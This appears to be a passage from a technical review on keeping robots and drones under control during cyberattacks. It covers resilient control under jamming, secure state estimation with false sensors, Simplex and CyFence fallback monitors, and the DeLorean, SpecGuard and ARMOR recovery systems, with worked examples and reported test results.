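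Operators also need a quick way to undo mistakes. Humphrey recommends giving them a clear channel for reporting legitimate traffic that a policy has blocked. He also advises treating every exception as a possible route for an attacker, since one added in a hurry to restart a stopped robot can remain long after the false alarm.

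## Which methods keep a robot under control while an attack continues?

A defender can withdraw a tablet's permissions, but a radio jammer outside the building or a transmitter that imitates satellites has no permissions to withdraw. While such an attack lasts, the robot has to steer with missing or false data. Control researchers have designed methods for handling lost messages, false sensor readings, and control software that an attacker has taken over. Some of these methods come with mathematical guarantees that hold only under stated conditions, while others are supported only by test results.

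### Blocked messages

Suppose a small robot balances on two wheels, and a computer nearby sends the commands that keep it upright. In every cycle in which a command arrives, the robot's tilt halves. In every cycle that a jammer blocks, the tilt grows by a factor of 1.2. If the jammer blocks a share p of the cycles, the average factor per cycle is

1.2ᵖ · 0.5¹⁻ᵖ

The tilt dies away if this factor is below 1, which means

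p < ln 2 / (ln 2 + ln 1.2) ≈ 0.79

The robot therefore stays stable if the jammer blocks fewer than about 79% of cycles on average. The order of the blocked cycles doesn't change the final tilt, but it changes how far the robot leans along the way. If the jammer blocks 7 of 10 cycles, a tilt of 5 degrees shrinks to about 2 degrees by the end. But if the seven blocked cycles come first, the tilt reaches 18 degrees before it shrinks, and a real robot might fall over.

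De Persis and Tesi (2013), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, proved a general version of this result for linear machines. Denial of service here means that an attacker interrupts communication. The attacker may block sensor readings and commands together, on any schedule, as long as the total blocked time up to every moment t is at most

κ + t/τ

Here 1/τ is the share of time that the attacker can block in the long run, and κ is an extra allowance, for example for a blockage at the start. During a blockage, the motors keep following the last command they received. At other times, the system sends a new reading before the state has moved too far from the last one it sent. If no acknowledgement comes back, it keeps trying, so control resumes as soon as the jamming stops. The deviation then dies away exponentially if

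1/τ < (λ − δ) / (λ + ρ)

The rate λ is how fast the deviation shrinks under uninterrupted control, and ρ is an upper bound on how fast it grows during a blockage. The penalty for updating the command only intermittently is δ, which must be smaller than λ. With δ = 0, λ = ln 2 and ρ = ln 1.2, the limit is again 79%. The proof sometimes requires a ρ above the true growth rate, which makes the guaranteed share smaller than what the machine could tolerate.

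The theorem leaves out disturbances such as wind and vibration. This is a serious gap because its condition limits only the total blocked time since the start, so an attacker can wait and then block many cycles in a row. Suppose the jammer leaves the balancing robot alone for 100 cycles and then blocks the next 100, an average of only 50%. Without disturbances, the tilt nearly vanishes before the jamming begins and stays negligible. But if vibration keeps the tilt at a hundredth of a degree until the jamming starts, the tilt passes 30 degrees after 44 blocked cycles. A real robot therefore also needs a limit on the length of each blockage.

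The right motor command in the meantime depends on the machine. *Finite-Time Stability Under Denial of Service* (2020) describes a simulated attack that blocks commands to an unstable system more than 80% of the time. Holding the last command stabilised the system, but replacing it with zero did not reliably do so. The warehouse robot should stop instead.

A lost command affects the control loop in the same way whether a jammer blocks it or a policy enforcement point discards it. If the balancing robot already loses half of its cycles to a jammer, its access controls can reject commands in at most another 29% of cycles before the robot becomes unstable.

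### Outvoting false sensors

A robot with five independent position sensors can tolerate two false readings if it uses the median, which is the middle reading when all five are sorted. Suppose the robot is at 5 metres and an attacker makes two sensors report 9. The readings are 5, 5, 5, 9 and 9, so the median is 5. Real readings contain noise, but the median still falls within the range of the three genuine readings, however extreme the false ones are.

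If the attacker controls three of the five sensors, the median is 9 metres. No other calculation on these readings could reliably find the robot's position, because the same five readings would appear if the robot were at 9 metres and two sensors falsely reported 5.

A system is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to work out its state. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found that an estimator for a linear system can correct for any q false sensors exactly when the system stays observable after the removal of any 2q sensors.

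The proof compares pairs of possible states. For every pair, more than 2q sensors must give different readings in the two states at some point during the period the estimator considers. If only 2q sensors did, the attacker could falsify half of them. Then q sensors would support each state, and the estimator could not determine which was correct.

The rule holds for false readings of any size, whether the attacker tampers with a sensor or its network link. It assumes that untampered readings contain no noise and that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues also show that, broadly, a better controller can't overcome the limit. If some controller can stabilise the system using the attacked readings, an estimator can also recover the state from them. Designers can therefore combine a resilient estimator with an ordinary controller.

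The warehouse robot falls well short of this condition because only its laser system measures its position. To tolerate one false position source, it would need three sources, such as the laser, a camera that reads floor markers and a set of radio beacons. Three satellite receivers would satisfy the formula but not provide this protection, because one fake signal could give all three a false position.

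Authentication limits how many readings an attacker can falsify, but other access controls can weaken the robot's defense. In the five-sensor example, a false alarm could make the system cut off one of the three uncompromised sensors, leaving two correct readings and two false ones, so the vote is tied.

### Staying safe without knowing which sensor is false

Many robots have too few sensors for a majority vote. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, designed a method for drones that may not be able to tell which sensors are uncompromised. They call it "zero-trust sensor fusion" because it trusts no sensor in advance. The software considers every combination of sensors that could be uncompromised. For each one, it calculates which states would fit the recent readings and commands, given a known limit on sensor noise. A safety filter then changes the planned command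 as little as possible to keep the drone safe in all of those states.

Suppose the warehouse robot's laser system puts the next rack 3 metres away and its camera puts it 1 metre away. With this method, the robot would slow down for a rack at 1 metre. It would lose some time if the camera was wrong, but it would not hit the rack in either case. The method also needs fewer sensors than a vote. The system has to stay observable after any q sensors are removed, whereas a vote requires this for any 2q. Under that condition, the possible states form a finite list if there is no noise. With noise, each entry on the list becomes a small region.

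The theorem guarantees safety only if the filter can always find a suitable command. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to verify in advance and that some attacks make it impossible. For example, if the robot might be speeding towards either the rack on its left or the rack on its right, it can't brake for both possibilities. In their drone experiments, the fallback was to command zero velocity.

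Under a sensor attack, a real drone behaved unsafely without the filter and safely with it. But the filter used a simplified linear model of horizontal flight and relied on the autopilot to follow its velocity commands. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover attacks that prevent the autopilot from following them, such as falsifying readings from the gyroscope, which measures rotation.

Drones in a group can also correct their positions using other drones whose positions are reliable. If an attacker shifts every drone's satellite position by the same amount, the distances between the reported positions don't change, so the drones can't detect the shift by comparing distances. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) presents a defence in which some drones, called anchors, have a separate position reference. The others correct their own positions by measuring their distance to nearby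 drones. In simulation, an attack that shifted positions by up to 1 centimetre per second for 400 seconds produced an error of 3.6 metres without the defence. With it, the error was 0.45 metres for the anchors and 0.56 metres for the rest.

### Simplex: a fallback controller

An attacker who takes over the program that calculates a robot's commands can endanger the robot even if its position estimates are good. The Simplex design, which dates from the 1990s, pairs a complex controller with a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify. A trusted monitor checks the machine's state every cycle and hands control to the fallback before the state leaves the recoverable region, the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the machine safe.

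Suppose the warehouse robot has a top speed of 1 metre per second, and its fallback controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The robot needs 50 centimetres to stop from full speed and must stay at least 30 centimetres from the rack, so at full speed the recoverable region ends 80 centimetres from the rack. The robot can travel another 10 centimetres before the next check, so the monitor must switch controllers if, at any check, the robot is at full speed and less than 90 centimetres from the rack.

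The monitor acts on the robot's position and speed, so it doesn't need to recognise malicious software, a strange command or any other evidence of an attack. The guarantee holds only if the model of the brakes is correct and the attacker can't alter or bypass the monitor or the fallback.

It also depends on correct sensor data. If the laser system overstates the distance by 50 centimetres, the monitor switches when the rack is really about 40 centimetres away, and the robot hits it at almost half its full speed. A designer could reduce this risk by making the monitor use the nearest position consistent with the sensor readings, as the secure safety filter does.

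A drone's fallback controller has to keep the drone flying, so it needs its own reliable estimate of tilt and speed, as well as direct access to the motors.

### CyFence: checking commands in protected hardware

A monitor on the same computer as the main controller needs protection from anything that compromises that controller. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates selected programs and memory from everything else. The main controller stays outside it because large, frequently updated programs are harder to verify. The environment contains the sensor inputs, the controller's original settings, a check on the system's behaviour and the response to a failed check.

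The check first confirms that the controller has produced its output on time. It then compares the system's response with two limits that close in on the target value:

target ± e^(−ωξt)

Here t is time, ω describes how quickly the control loop responds, and ξ describes how strongly it damps oscillations. If the response crosses either limit, a second controller takes over. That controller has no outside connection, so an attacker can't reach it over a network.

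The team tested CyFence on a simulated car's anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels' slip near the value that gives the best grip. The target slip was 0.12, and the attacks changed it. The table gives the distance the car needed to slow from 35 to 5 metres per second.

| Target slip | Without CyFence | With CyFence | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | 62.9 m | 62.9 m | – |
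| 0.1 | 63.6 m | 63.6 m | 0.88 s |
| 0.5 | 71.9 m | 64.2 m | 0.29 s |
| 0.9 | 90.7 m | 63.9 m | 0.18 s |

CyFence removed almost all the extra distance in the two serious attacks. It was slowest to detect the mildest attack, which added less than a metre even without protection. On a small processor board, the check took 0.5 milliseconds per cycle, or 0.03 milliseconds with values calculated in advance. The brake loop has 5 milliseconds per cycle, so the slower version uses a tenth of that time.

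Longari and colleagues argue that an attack is harmless while the response stays within the limits, because the system is still approaching its target. This is reasonable if the target is steady and the measurements are noise-free. But the gap between the limits shrinks towards zero, so ordinary noise would eventually push measurements outside them. A working robot would need a minimum gap, which would leave an attacker some room to interfere. Its targets also change often, and the limits would have to restart each time.

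CyFence treats data from outside sensors as genuine, so it doesn't protect against a spoofed sensor. The second controller is easier to design for brakes, where the goal is always to stop the car. For more complex machines, such as robots that work beside people, Longari and colleagues suggest shutting the machine down, but that wouldn't be safe for a drone in flight.

### Recovery on drones and rovers

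Other researchers try to finish the mission despite the attack, because a drone that lands at once may come down somewhere dangerous or where the attacker can seize it. PID-Piper, which also limits hidden attacks, runs a neural network alongside the normal controller. The network is trained on attack-free missions to predict what the controller should command. When their commands differ for long enough, the vehicle follows the network until they match again. In its original tests, PID-Piper completed 25 of 30 simulated missions under sudden attacks, without a crash.

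It did much worse when several kinds of sensor were attacked at once. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, found that it completed every simulated mission with one kind of sensor under attack, 20% with two, and none with three or more. They also tested an older method that disconnects every sensor after an alarm and steers by predictions from past states. This method completed 82% to 90% of missions, but it also disconnected sensors that still worked. In one flight with two of five sensors under attack, a drone using it climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and landed 15 metres from its destination.

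Their own system, DeLorean, disconnects only the sensors it identifies as false. It examines how errors developed over several steps and uses a probabilistic model to trace them to particular sensors. It then replaces the missing readings with predictions. In a flight similar to the one that landed 15 metres off, DeLorean kept the drone within 1.5 metres of its path during the first attack and landed it at its destination.

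DeLorean completed most missions even with all five kinds of sensor under attack. This is consistent with the rule of Fawzi and colleagues, which covers systems that have no trustworthy readings to start from. DeLorean begins each mission with trustworthy readings and predicts forward from them. Its predictions get worse with time, so the method works only if the attack ends soon. In these tests, an attacker could reach the vehicle only within 200 metres.

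The stored history also has to start before the attack. A slow satellite attack could go undetected for 15 to 18 seconds, so DeLorean kept at least 15 seconds of history. One attack that gradually increased the error lasted longer than the stored history and moved a simulated drone 3.3 metres before the alarm. DeLorean still recovered the drone because its history was only slightly corrupted.

A vehicle can complete its mission and still be unsafe on the way. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, trained a neural network to recover from attacks while obeying 12 rules, such as staying at least 5 metres from obstacles and inside a virtual boundary. The network learned by trial and error in simulation, where its reward depended on how well it followed each rule. After an alarm, it takes over from the normal controller and, like DeLorean, works from a reconstructed state.

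Both parts were necessary. When the normal controller used the reconstructed state, the vehicles completed only 46% of missions, because that controller overreacts during attacks. When the learned controller ran without reconstruction, 68% of the rule violations the attacks aimed to cause still occurred. The full system reduced this to 13.5%.

The most recent of these systems, ARMOR, needs no alarm. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained it in two stages. First, one network summarized the drone's state using simulator data on which sensor was false and by how much, and the controller learned to fly using that summary. A second network, the only one of the two used in flight, then learned to produce the same summary from the last 200 time steps of sensor data alone.

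| System and vehicles | Attack | Missions completed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLorean, simulated drone and rover | One to three kinds of sensor | 100% | None |
| DeLorean, simulated drone and rover | All five kinds | 82% | 4% |
| DeLorean, three real drones and a rover | One to three kinds | 100% | None |
| DeLorean, three real drones and a rover | All five kinds | 80% | None |
| SpecGuard, simulated drone and rover | One kind, sudden | 92% | None |
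| SpecGuard, simulated drone and rover | One kind, gradual | 90% | None |
| SpecGuard, real drone | One kind | 90% | None |
| SpecGuard, real rover | One kind | 100% | None |
| ARMOR, simulated drone | One kind | 83–94% | None |
| ARMOR, simulated drone | Gradual satellite attack | 81% | None |

### What the completion rates depend on

The same system can score very differently in another test. In the SpecGuard study, PID-Piper and DeLorean each completed fewer than half of their missions, even though only one kind of sensor gave false readings. The scores probably differ partly because the DeLorean tests had no obstacles and counted a mission as successful if it ended within 10 metres of the destination, while the SpecGuard tests included built-up areas and allowed only 5 metres. Of DeLorean's failures there, 81% ended in a collision. A warehouse robot with 80 centimetres free on each side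 would need a much stricter test than either.

ARMOR's path error averaged 0.1 metres during ordinary attacks on the satellite receiver and 3.2 metres during gradual ones. The 0.1-metre average covers only the period of the attack, so it doesn't explain why 13% of the missions with ordinary attacks ended more than 5 metres from their target.

Learned controllers also do worse against unfamiliar attacks. When Dash and colleagues trained ARMOR only on false satellite positions and then attacked the gyroscope, it completed 60% of missions without a crash. When they attacked the accelerometer as well, it completed 50% and crashed in 10%. An older learned controller completed no missions in either case. SpecGuard's rule violations rose to 24% when satellite and gyroscope readings were both false.

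The experiments on real vehicles are valuable but small. SpecGuard flew or drove only 20 missions on each of two real vehicles, and ARMOR has flown only in simulation. In the DeLorean and SpecGuard tests, the researchers added false values in software instead of broadcasting real signals. One group at the University of British Columbia developed all four systems and ran these comparisons.

None of the four methods comes with a proof that the vehicle will stay stable or safe. PID-Piper, SpecGuard and ARMOR steer with learned controllers. DeLorean's recovery controller uses a conventional mathematical method, but in the tests it relied on PID-Piper's learned detector to signal an attack.

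A robot recovering from an attack also needs a suitable destination. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) points out that some earlier methods require planners to choose safe places before the mission. A drone following such a plan can't adapt if the chosen landing spot is no longer clear.

### Tests with zero trust in place

None of these papers reports a test with zero trust access controls running. The DeLorean and SpecGuard studies leave attacks on software and communication to other defences, and the ARMOR study assumes that the attacker can't compromise the drone's software. CyFence needs genuine data from the network but doesn't authenticate it. Tan and colleagues' "zero-trust" method applies the idea to sensors and doesn't use attestation or permissions.

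The two kinds of defence could interfere with each other because they share a computer and sensors. SpecGuard added 14% to 15% to processor time on the real vehicles. ROS 2 security alone left little spare capacity on the four-legged robot that Mejía and colleagues tested, so a small computer might not be able to run both. DeLorean also depends on the sensors it has identified as uncompromised, and its tests don't show what would happen if a policy decision point cut off one of them during a recovery.
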